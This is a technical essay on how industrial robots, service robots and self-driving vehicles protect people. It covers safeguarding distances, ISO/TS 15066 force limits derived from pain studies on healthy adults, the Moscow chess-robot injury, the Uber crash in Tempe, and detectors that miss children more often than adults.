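The standard has also mattered more in Europe since 7 September 2026, when the EU published its reference in the Official Journal. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, robot makers and installers who follow it can now presume that they meet the safety requirements of EU machinery law that it covers. The same article gives the default reliability for the protective stop as performance level d, on a scale from a to e. A camera system that triggers that stop would have to be about as reliable, unless a fuller risk assessment justified a different level.

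### Shrinking the zone by recognising people

A zone that reacts to everything also stops the arm for passing carts and for people who aren't working with it. Several research groups have added cameras to recover some of the lost output. Whether a recognition error can then hurt someone depends on what the camera controls.

Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people went in two robot cells over several shifts, but the camera did not control the robots. Software labelled each person as working at the cell or passing through, then replayed the recorded movements against several possible protective fields and counted the stops that each would have caused. With a large field, the arm can move fast but more passers-by trigger stops, so shrinking the field reduces stops but requires a slower arm or harder braking. The software recommended the field that would lose the least time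 overall.

In the cell Bajrami and colleagues describe in detail, the recommended protective distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. For the example arm above, the same cut would mean slowing from about 1.57 to 1.27 m/s. Even so, they measured an average productivity gain of 9% across the two cells, though they call their results indicative because the sample is small. A safety engineer reviews each recommendation before anyone changes the field, and the laser scanner still stops the arm for any object. If the camera mistakes a worker for a passer-by, the field may be less productive, but the worker keeps the full protective distance for the arm's speed.

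Other systems use recognition while the arm is moving. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) used a depth camera and learned models to find people, and in some versions individual body parts. When someone came close, the robot slowed enough that contact with the nearest body part would stay within the force limits. This cut the cycle time of a screwdriving task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They call the work a feasibility study and say the system is not certified or ready for use.

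Recognition also takes time, which increases the protective distance. Bricher and Müller measured the delay by flashing a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb lit just after the camera had captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. In the worked example, each extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 26 cm to the protective distance, so a slow model can cancel much of the reduction that recognition allows.

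The largest reported gain comes from Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. Their baseline was a standard controller that assumes the person is always approaching at 1.6 m/s, even if they are standing still. With the settings used, the baseline has to stop the robot arm whenever someone is within 0.49 m, and can move it towards the person at 1 m/s only if they are at least 1.48 m away. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, the baseline completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, while one of the new controllers completed 994. That controller used the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap between them and the robot.

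Better tracking probably accounts for only part of that difference. The baseline could only slow down along its planned path, whereas the controller that completed 994 laps could also steer around the person. As a result, that controller strayed much further from the path, which could be a problem in a crowded cell.

The new controllers depend on a camera that tracks 18 points on the body. If the controllers can't find a safe movement, they fail safe by braking as hard as possible. But they calculate the safety limits from the tracked points, so a person whom the tracker misses adds no limit. The controllers would then accept a movement through the space where that person is standing. Parma and colleagues added a combined radar and camera sensor as a second check on the person's position, which should make such misses rarer.

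A similar system, described in *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025), tracks 34 joints but bases its safety limits on the head and hands. It uses a detection confidence threshold of 52, chosen to suit indoor settings. The detection confidence for someone bending behind a workbench might fall below that threshold, though the person would be just as easy to injure.

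*A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (2025) describes a system that detects people with an ordinary colour camera. It also describes earlier workstations that used face recognition and body pose to adjust the robot to the individual operator. Recognising individuals goes further than detecting people and adds another possible error, because a frail worker mistaken for a robust colleague could get the robot speed meant for that colleague.

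Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed using a shorter distance for recognised machines, such as driverless carts, rather than slowing for recognised people. Designers can build this so that the full distance applies to anything the system hasn't identified. Failing to identify something would then only cause delay.

A wrong label would still be dangerous. If the example system assumed that carts travel at 0.5 m/s, it would allow them a distance of 0.75 m. A walking person needs 1.19 m, so a person labeled as a cart would get 44 cm too little. People and carts are also easy to confuse on the evidence that Himmelsbach and colleagues considered. Their thermal cameras could detect a person up to 4 m away, but clothing and helmets hide much of the body's heat. They decided that weight on a pressure-sensitive floor was not sufficient evidence, because a cart's wheel may carry 50 to 200 kg and a worker's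 foot up to 60 kg. The real overlap is wider, since a worker walking with a load can put 120 kg on one foot.

Robots can provide some of this protection without recognising people. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* describes a system that treats whatever enters the workspace as a single rigid body and recalculates the protective distance as the situation changes. The calculation uses the object's position and how fast things are moving, so the system doesn't have to determine whether the object is a person.

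A designer can also keep a scanner that stops the arm for any object and use the camera only to determine whether the arm slows down earlier. In the worked example, this is safe for a walking person as long as the protective field stays at 1.19 m, the distance needed at full speed. If the camera misses someone, the arm stops more abruptly but still in time. Shrinking the field to 0.79 m would be unsafe, because that distance is enough only if the arm has already slowed to 0.5 m/s. If the camera missed someone, the arm would still be at full speed when they reached the field, which would be 40 cm too short.

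## Robots that are allowed to touch people

Keeping a distance doesn't work when a person and a robot arm handle the same part at the same time, because the arm would hardly ever move. Factories use *power and force limiting* for such tasks, which lets the arm touch people but keeps its speed, force and pressure under set limits. A worker who reaches across its path for a screw may be nudged on the forearm but not injured.

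These limits apply to everyone, so the robot doesn't need to identify the person it touches. But the designer still has to know how much force that person's body can bear, and the main studies tested only healthy adults of working age.

### Pinned or pushed

The limits depend on whether the person can get away. IBF Solutions describes two kinds of contact. In a *quasi-static* contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table, and the person can't pull free. In a *transient* contact, the robot only pushes the body part, which can move aside. ISO/TS 15066 treats contacts shorter than half a second as transient and allows at least twice as much force in them as in quasi-static contacts, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a sustained one. One collision can include both kinds, for example if a robot arm strikes someone's chest and then presses them against a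 shelf.

The same push hurts more through a narrow edge than through a padded surface, so the specification limits pressure as well as force. Its clamping limits for the chest are 140 N of force and, at the breastbone, 120 N/cm² of pressure. The pressure limit is stricter when the contact area is smaller than about 1.2 cm² (140/120). A tool edge that touches 0.8 cm² of skin, for example, may press with no more than 96 N. Robot makers round off robot arms to spread the force, but a factory can concentrate it again by fitting a narrow gripper.

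The limits also vary by body region. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed clamping limits for blunt contact that range from 50 N on the jaw muscle to 190 N on the palm of the dominant hand. A robot usually can't tell which part it is about to hit, so the designer works out which parts it could reach and uses the lowest of their limits.

That calculation depends on the person's height. An arm that sweeps across a room 95 cm above the floor will hit a standing adult at about the hip, but it may hit a four-year-old in the face. Behrens and Pliske's clamping limit is 100 N for the pelvic bone and 50 N for the jaw muscle, both for adults. An arm designed to the pelvic limit could therefore press on a child's face with twice the force allowed for an adult's jaw.

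### From a force limit to a speed limit

The force of a blow builds up only after contact, when the robot has little time to react. Engineers therefore convert the force limit into a limit on the arm's speed before contact. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the conversion from a model of two masses joined by a spring. One mass, *m*ᵣ, is the robot's effective mass, the share of its mass that counts in the collision, and it moves at speed *v*. The other, *m*ₕ, is the effective mass of the body part, which is at rest. The spring, with stiffness *k*, represents the soft tissue.

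When the two meet, the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both are moving at the same speed, since the spring then stops compressing. Conservation of momentum gives that shared speed as *m*ᵣ*v*/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). The kinetic energy lost by that moment is ½*μv*², where *μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ) is the combined effective mass, and all of it has gone into the spring. A spring compressed to a force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

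*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

ISO/TS 15066 derives the same formula by assuming that the robot and the body don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because any bounce comes after the force peaks.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for the chest: a clamping limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. For a brief impact, the force limit doubles to 280 N. If the robot's effective mass is 20 kg, the reduced mass *μ* is 13.3 kg and the arm may move at up to 280/√(13.3 × 25,000), or about 0.485 m/s, which is less than a third of walking speed.

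If the arm could pin the person against a wall, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body's mass as infinite, because a pinned chest can't recoil. This makes *μ* equal to the robot's 20 kg. With the clamping limit of 140 N, the permitted speed falls to about 0.20 m/s.

The robot's effective mass is an estimate. The specification uses half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload, so an arm with 30 kg of moving parts carrying a 5 kg component would have an effective mass of 20 kg. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this estimate was often too high, which slows the robot needlessly. In some arm positions it was too low, so the resulting speed limit could be unsafe. A lighter robot can safely move faster. Halving the effective mass to 10 kg raises the limit for a brief impact to 0.63 m/s.

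The formula also requires an assumption about how the person will move, because *v* is the speed at which the person and the robot approach each other. Someone who walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s exceeds the chest limit, and limiting the robot's speed can't prevent this because it caps only the robot's contribution to *v*.

### Why a lighter person looks safer

ISO/TS 15066 assumes a body weight of 75 kg. If the chest makes up the same share of a child's body mass, an effective mass of 15 kg corresponds to a child of about 28 kg. This table shows the formula's results for that child and for the adult, with a 20 kg robot and the same tissue stiffness in both cases.

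| Contact with the chest | Force limit | Combined mass *μ* | Permitted speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, brief impact | 280 N | 13.3 kg | 0.485 m/s |
| Child, brief impact, adult force limit | 280 N | 8.6 kg | 0.605 m/s |
| Child, brief impact, half the adult limit | 140 N | 8.6 kg | 0.302 m/s |
| Adult or child, pinned, adult force limit | 140 N | 20 kg | 0.198 m/s |

With the adult force limit, the robot may hit the child about 25% faster than the adult. The physics is sound, because a lighter body moves out of the way more easily and less of the robot's energy goes into compressing the tissue. The mistake is to change the mass without changing the force limit. The limit would have to fall by about 20%, to 225 N, just to bring the child's permitted speed down to the adult's. If the child's chest were also softer, the formula would allow a still higher speed, because a lower *k*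 also shrinks the denominator.

The formula also leaves out what happens to the person after contact. At the moment of greatest force, the adult's chest is moving backwards at 0.16 m/s, and the child's chest is moving at 0.35 m/s at the higher permitted speed. A shove that doesn't injure the ribs can still knock someone over, and for a frail adult the fall may be worse than the contact.

When the robot pins someone, the calculation does not include body mass, so the force limit is the only remaining input that could protect the child.

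A robot that can't identify the person it will touch has to keep to the lowest speed limit for anyone it might touch. If the correct force limit for the child were 140 N, the speed limit would be 0.302 m/s for everybody. A designer who is unsure which force limit goes with which body mass can combine the lowest force limit with the heaviest body, which gives 0.24 m/s. Both calculations are easy once the child's force limit is known.

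### How the limits were measured

The best-known measurements of when pressure becomes painful come from Mainz, where Muttray, Melia and colleagues tested 100 healthy adults for *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014). Participants were aged 18 to 66, with a median age of 31.5; 57 were men, and 40 worked in the metal industry. A machine pressed a blunt metal rod with a face of about 1.9 cm² against 29 points on the body, raising the force by 5 N per second at most of them. Participants pressed a switch as soon as the pressure became painful, and the rod withdrew. The team tested each point three times but did not test the chest muscle in women.

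Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the jaw muscle, the median threshold was 15 N, but a tenth of participants felt pain at 9 N or less and another tenth only at 26 N or more. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 N and the corresponding figures were 35 and 102 N. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference among these participants.

Pain is a useful limit because it normally starts well before injury. Muttray and colleagues found only 16 small bruises after 12,047 measurements, although temporary reddening of the skin was more common.

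However, these results supplied only the pressure limits for clamping in the ISO/TS 15066 table. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) reports that the preliminary limits and the stiffness values came from a literature survey and had not been verified in experiments on people. The 140 N and 25 N/mm in the chest example are therefore less well supported than their precision suggests.

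Behrens and Pliske set out to replace the preliminary values. Between 2015 and 2019, their teams in Magdeburg tested 112 adults in five groups. They tested clamping with a hand-cranked version of the Mainz method. To test impacts, they swung a weighted pendulum at the participant, a little faster each time, until the participant said "stop". Participants wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up. The team did not test the neck muscle, because a blow there could make someone lose consciousness. They estimated its limits from those for the jaw.

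For the breastbone, they proposed limits of 90 N for clamping and 110 N for impact, compared with 140 N and 280 N in the chest example. The impact limit is based on data from 20 people. With 110 N and the other inputs unchanged, the permitted speed falls from 0.485 to 0.19 m/s. This is only a rough indication, because Behrens and Zimmermann warn that using the new limits with the old stiffness values would give incorrect test results. But it suggests that the usual practice of doubling the clamping limit for brief contacts is too generous for the chest. In the Magdeburg data, the impact limit for blunt contact ranged from 1.1 times the clamping limit at the temple to 2.8 times at the end joint of the forefinger.

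The Magdeburg team also repeated the Mainz pressure tests on 11 people and mostly got much lower values. Its limit was 70 N/cm² instead of 120 for the breastbone, and 30 instead of 110 for the jaw muscle. The two teams agreed much more closely on the force at which people felt pain, so they may have calculated pressure differently. Eleven people is a small sample, but Behrens and Pliske say a South Korean study from 2019 got similar results. Until somebody explains the gap, the lower values are the safer choice.

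Both the specification and the Magdeburg proposals set the limit at the third quartile, so three quarters of the measured pain thresholds fall below it. About three in four of the healthy adults tested would therefore feel some pain at the limit. The low number of bruises in Mainz doesn't show that this is harmless for the most sensitive people, because each test stopped at the participant's own threshold. In Magdeburg, the lowest pain threshold measured for clamping at the breastbone was 9.9 N. The proposed limit is nine times that, and the test never exposed that participant to such a force.

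*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* distinguishes the onset of pain from the most pain a person will bear. At one measuring point, pain began at pressures from 6 to 127 N/cm². A single number per body region leaves out a lot of variation, even before children or frail adults are considered.

### People the tests left out

None of these teams in Mainz and Magdeburg set out to test children or frail adults. Muttray and colleagues excluded anyone under 18, pregnant women, people on blood thinners, and people with osteoporosis or pain disorders. Behrens and Pliske rejected candidates past working age, and physicians then screened out anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results. Behrens and Zimmermann explain that working-age people are the most likely to work with such robots, which is a fair reason to focus on them when setting a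 factory standard.

The exclusions also made sense for the volunteers' safety, but they removed the people whose pain is the least reliable warning of injury. Someone with brittle bones might feel pain at the same force as a healthy adult and suffer a fracture soon after, while nerve damage from diabetes might keep a person from feeling anything until the injury has happened. The finding that age made little difference concerns when healthy adults up to 66 feel pain, so it doesn't support using the same limits on an eighty-year-old's ribs.

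DGUV, the German accident insurance body, funded the Mainz study of pain thresholds. Its summary of the study, *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, calls the thresholds a safe limit for healthy people but warns that they "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

A designer can still add a safety margin. Because speed is proportional to *F*, halving the force limit halves the speed, and the robot then takes about twice as long over each movement. But these studies can't provide a reason for halving the limit rather than cutting it to a third or a tenth.

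### Workplaces for working adults

The same assumption is explicit in the current standard. Zanella and colleagues say that Annex M of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 contains the specification's contact limits unchanged. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance and isn't binding.

The scope of that edition excludes hazards "when the public or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). It also excludes service robots, household products and robots used in a person's healthcare. The introduction describes the intended setting as workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access and the people allowed in are "working adults".

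The standard's scope leaves out "non-working adults", such as a retired employee who visits former colleagues. That person may be a guest of the company but hasn't been trained to work near the robot. The scope also leaves out children, so an employer who opens the factory to families for a day can't rely on the standard for the hazards this creates, even if the robots run as usual.

Because of this exclusion, a designer can't cite compliance with ISO 10218-2 as evidence that such a robot is safe in a café or a school. The exclusion doesn't mean that the robot is dangerous to the public or that the law forbids using it there. The age limits also differ between standards. The safeguarding distances in the previous section cover people aged 14 and over, so a 15-year-old visitor may be within the assumptions for a fence but outside those for a robot that touches people.

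Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, wearable devices that assist movement, and machines that carry people. These robots are used in homes and care settings, where the user may well be old or ill. The edition calls for designers to consider children, elderly people and pregnant women, but it lacks a complete set of limits for them and leaves fuller numerical data to a possible later edition.

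Humanoid robots add a hazard that the speed formula doesn't address. A fixed arm can usually stop safely, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall over. When a rigid pole 1.5 m tall topples from upright, its top hits the floor at about 6.6 m/s, more than 13 times the chest limit above. A humanoid would not fall exactly like a pole, but slow arm movements wouldn't make it safe beside a toddler. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. A humanoid sold for the home would still need a different basis for its limits.

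### The chess robot in Moscow

In July 2022, a chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a tournament in Moscow. The Associated Press's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes a video in which the robot takes one of the boy's pieces, then grabs his finger as he tries to make his move, and four adults struggle to free him. The president of the Moscow Chess Federation said the federation had rented the robot, which had appeared at many earlier events without incident. The boy came back the next day with his finger in a cast and finished the tournament, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger* (2022).

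International Business Times reported that Sergey Smagin, a vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said the child had apparently broken the safety rules by not waiting for the robot to finish. If so, the design failed because it assumed that players wait their turn. Its *design person* was patient, a poor match for an excited seven-year-old. An adult who moved early could have put a finger in the same place, so recognising the player as a child would have helped only if the robot then behaved differently.

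The earlier events without incident are weak evidence that the robot was safe, because it may simply be that nobody had put a finger in the gripper at the wrong moment.

Limiting the force would have protected the boy whether or not he waited. A chess piece weighs perhaps 100 g, and a gripper needs only a few newtons to lift it. In the Mainz study, nine in ten adults felt no pain on the pad of the index finger below 35 N. A gripper limited to 5 N would leave a wide margin for a child's smaller finger. The arm would need its own limit so that it couldn't crush a hand against the board.

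This approach starts from the force the task needs, so the designer doesn't have to know exactly how much a child can bear. It suits robots that move chess pieces and other light objects. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 gives manufacturers some incentive to build such robots, because it sets lighter control requirements for a class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, as IBF Solutions explains. A robot that lifts a patient or a crate of bottles can't be that weak, so its designer still needs to know what the most fragile person within reach can withstand.

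## Road vehicles: avoiding an obstacle without knowing what it is

No design can make a car harmless to people it hits at road speed, so a self-driving vehicle has to avoid hitting them. It has to detect where they are and predict where they are heading, but it may not have to identify them as people. In a fatal crash in 2018, a test vehicle detected a pedestrian early enough to stop but didn't brake in time, largely because it based its prediction of her path on how it classified her, and that classification kept changing.

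### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV run by Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, and the SUV was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, obtained the vehicle's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the labels the software gave her and where it expected her to go.

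| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
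| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors first registered her when she was about 107 m away, and the software tracked her until the crash. But it never labelled her a pedestrian, and it relied on labels to predict where objects would go. It gave each recognised object a likely goal, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed. Because her label kept changing, the software couldn't tell that she had been moving steadily across the road.

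The software labeled an object "other" when it couldn't identify it. It gave such objects no goal, treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. The software was therefore least cautious with objects it couldn't identify, the reverse of a *fallback default*, which protects people when the system is unsure.

The label "pedestrian" wouldn't have solved the problem immediately either. Uber's software did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk were trying to cross the road. It could predict such a crossing from their movement, but only if it labelled them as pedestrians continuously.

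At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then withheld the brakes for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*, while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. It didn't alert the operator when this delay began. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres.

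After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began slowing the SUV gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor management of safety risks among the contributing factors.

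### Whether the SUV could have stopped

A rough estimate, which is not the NTSB's, suggests that the SUV could have stopped in time if the changing labels had not delayed braking. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², so from 20 m/s the SUV needed 400/14, or about 29 m. It was about 50 m away when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Braking then would have left around 21 m to spare.

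This calculation ignores any delay and the time braking takes to build. Uber also limited how fast deceleration could increase, to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. Including that limit raises the stopping distance to about 42 m, which is still within the available distance.

By the time the software recognised the emergency, the SUV was only about 22 m away. Braking at once, under the same limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35, so removing action suppression alone would have helped little. The SUV had lost most of its chance to stop while the software was relabelling her and predicting the wrong path.

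The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement and assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17 successful runs, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so even a vehicle that can't stop in time may avoid a collision. Volvo's system recognised pedestrians, so these results support improving recognition as well as braking earlier.

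Uber made several changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for the possibility that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, let the software brake hard to reduce the impact of an unavoidable crash, and let braking increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and cut the maximum test speed to 25 mph.

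When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the SUV began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But the newer software correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the label were wrong again. Keeping her earlier positions is the change most likely to help in that case, because it lets the software use her movement however it labels her.

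### Why avoidance needs no labels

Bansal and colleagues prove the introduction's claim that staying outside every obstacle is the same as staying outside their union. Their proof covers a vehicle that has to reach a destination without hitting anything.

Let *x*ₜ be the vehicle's position at time step *t*, and let *O*ᵢ(*t*) be the ground that obstacle *i* occupies at that time. A route succeeds if the vehicle reaches its destination within a set number of steps and enters no obstacle beforehand. To score a route, write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Multiplying these quantities over all *M* obstacles checks whether the vehicle is clear at time *t*:

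1[*x*ₜ ∉ *O*₁(*t*)] × … × 1[*x*ₜ ∉ *O*ₘ(*t*)] = 1[*x*ₜ ∉ *O*₁(*t*) ∪ … ∪ *O*ₘ(*t*)]

Both sides equal 0 if there is any collision and 1 if there is none, so replacing the left side with the right side at every step does not change any route's score. A planner that chooses routes by this score will choose the same route whether its map labels each obstacle or only shows which ground is occupied.

However, the proof assumes that we already know which ground will be occupied at every future step. Uber's software located the woman reasonably well but incorrectly predicted where she would be.

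The score also counts every collision as equally bad. If a vehicle must either hit a deer or swerve into another car, a map of occupied ground gives it no basis for choosing.

### A simple check behind the learned detector

Most self-driving systems find obstacles with neural networks trained on labelled examples. Nobody can yet prove which obstacles such a network will find on a real road. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore analysed Depth Clustering, an older method that uses only geometry. They worked out how tall an obstacle must be for the method to find it at a given distance.

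The method uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. A vertical stack of beams points forward and down, and each beam measures the distance to the first thing it hits. On flat road, a line joining the points hit by neighbouring beams is nearly horizontal. Where a beam hits something upright, the line steepens. If the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in the tests), the software marks the point as an obstacle. It has no list of object categories, so it marks a sofa and a cyclist in the same way.

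In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues run this check alongside a complete self-driving system, Baidu's Apollo 5.0. If the lidar check finds an obstacle that the learned detector has missed, the software applies the brakes when the vehicle and the obstacle could collide before the vehicle can stop.

The researchers tested the lidar method on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the method to apply. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these and left 163 possible failures, which they examined by hand. In 153 cases the dataset's box was larger than the real obstacle or out of place, and in the other ten the method had split one vehicle into two. They found no obstacle that the method had missed.

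That is a good result, but it gives less assurance than 7,565 separate successes would, because the same obstacle appears in many consecutive lidar scans, as the split vehicle did. The scenes also contained no bad weather, and the researchers made the final judgements on their own method.

Their simulations tested whether the check could stop a vehicle in time. A car stood 10 to 100 m ahead in the vehicle's path, and the vehicle started at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s. In one set of runs, the researchers made the learned detector fail to report the car. In another, the vehicle braked from the first instant, which gave the best result braking could achieve. A third set used Apollo alone. There were 2,400 runs in all.

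The check comes with a maximum speed for its guarantee:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

Here *a* is the braking rate, *L* is the computing delay and *D* is the distance available for stopping. The calculated limit is 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph, for braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle at least 0.75 m tall. Runs with a failed detector had the same outcomes as runs with immediate braking below that speed, but more collisions above it.

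The limit implies a stopping distance of about 21 m. The assumed delay looks optimistic, since the two parts of the check had worst-case computing times of 38 and 10 milliseconds. Using the total of 48 milliseconds would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s, so the error hardly matters here.

A more serious limitation is that the check intervenes only when the learned detector has missed an obstacle altogether. Once the detector reports the obstacle, the check releases the brakes, even if a collision follows. Bansal and colleagues list Tempe among the crashes that motivated their design, saying that changing labels led the system to ignore the pedestrian's existence. But the NTSB's data show that Uber's software had an object on its list the whole time and predicted its path wrongly, so their check, as designed, might not have braked.

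### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers obstacles that are standing still and, by extension, those moving away, but not a person walking into the road. The collision-risk check allows for movement by including everywhere an obstacle could reach, given its position, speed and greatest possible acceleration. The check doesn't need a label for the obstacle, but somebody has to choose the greatest acceleration, and in doing so chooses a *design person*.

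Suppose an unknown object is 4 m to the side of the vehicle's path. If the software assumes the object will stay still, as Uber's did, it plans no response. If it assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the object could enter the path in 2.5 seconds, or in 1.3 seconds at a running speed of 3 m/s. Assuming that unknown objects may move protects a child without identifying one, but it also means treating every lamp post as something that could run into the path.

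An object's earlier positions help to distinguish people from fixed objects, though a child waiting at the kerb may be as still as a lamp post. A vehicle can exempt fixed objects from its default caution if engineers have already recorded them on a detailed map. Recognition software can exempt other objects, but a person it mislabels as a post then loses protection.

The sensor's range also limits the guarantee. Bansal and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A sensor that reaches 100 m on a clear day would reach 10 m in haze, and the simulated vehicle's speed limit would fall to about 12 m/s. Changing the software's settings can't restore the lost range, and even in clear air the sensor can't detect a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

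Small and low obstacles may also go undetected. In the simulation, the guarantee covers only obstacles at least 0.75 m tall, which includes the back of a car but not a person lying on the road. The researchers calculated that with the lidar on Waymo's vehicles, which has twice as many beams, the method would detect upright obstacles half a metre tall, shorter than a standing toddler, anywhere within its 75 m range.

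The guarantee does not cover very close obstacles, such as a child standing just in front of the bumper, because the method needs at least one lidar beam to hit the road in front of the obstacle. On Waymo's vehicles, the main lidar's lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 m away. The researchers excluded 5,194 labelled obstacles that were too close and suggest covering that area with extra sensors mounted lower down.

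### Children are harder to detect

A vehicle that brakes for every pedestrian it detects does not need to tell children from adults, but it protects children less well if it detects them less often. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that the leading detectors of the time performed clearly worse on children.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, measured the gap on a larger scale by running eight detectors on street photographs from four datasets. Two people had first labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult by appearance. The detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults.

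| Detector | Adults overlooked | Children overlooked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

Faster RCNN was among the most accurate detectors for both children and adults, yet it missed children five times as often as adults. CSP missed far more people, but its gap between the two groups was smaller. A buyer who compared only overall accuracy would choose Faster RCNN, probably rightly, without learning that it missed about a quarter of the children.

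These percentages describe single photographs, not crashes. A vehicle takes many images as it approaches someone, and it may also have lidar. The researchers counted a person as detected only if the detector's box overlapped the correct one by more than half, so some "overlooked" children were found but had a badly placed box. On the other hand, they left out pedestrians who were largely hidden or less than 50 pixels tall, who are presumably harder to detect. The sample contained 591 children and 19,524 adults. At night, the detectors overlooked 63% of children and 38% of adults, but the one dataset recorded entirely at night included only 68 children.

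Li and colleagues think the main reason may be that children look smaller in the image. A person's height in an image is roughly proportional to their real height divided by their distance. If a detector first finds an adult 1.7 m tall at 50 m, it would find a child 1.1 m tall at the same image height only at about 32 m. The simple estimate gave a stopping distance of 29 m from 20 m/s. The vehicle would therefore have 21 m to spare for the adult but only 3 m for the child, even though it uses the same braking rule for both.

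If size fully explains the detection gap for children, sharper cameras should help. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) treats that gap as established and tests eight detectors, including recent general-purpose ones, on a European dataset. It examines the effects of pose and of hidden joints such as hips or ankles, and whether gaps between groups persist among pedestrians of similar height in the image. Any gap that persisted would need an explanation other than size, such as a shortage of children in the training photographs.

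A geometric lidar check could help in the meantime, because it depends on an object's height and distance, not on how much it looks like the people in a training set. It would still detect short people later than tall ones if its beams were widely spaced.

Some researchers think vehicles should recognise people's age and respond to it. *VLM-VPI* (2026) criticises current systems for braking the same way for everyone, since children move less predictably and older people take longer to decide and to cross. This is a fair objection to a rule designed around a healthy adult. Designers can answer it by making the ordinary response safe for a child, or by using the label "child" only to add caution. In the second design, a child whom the software mistakes for an adult gets only the ordinary response, which may not be cautious enough.

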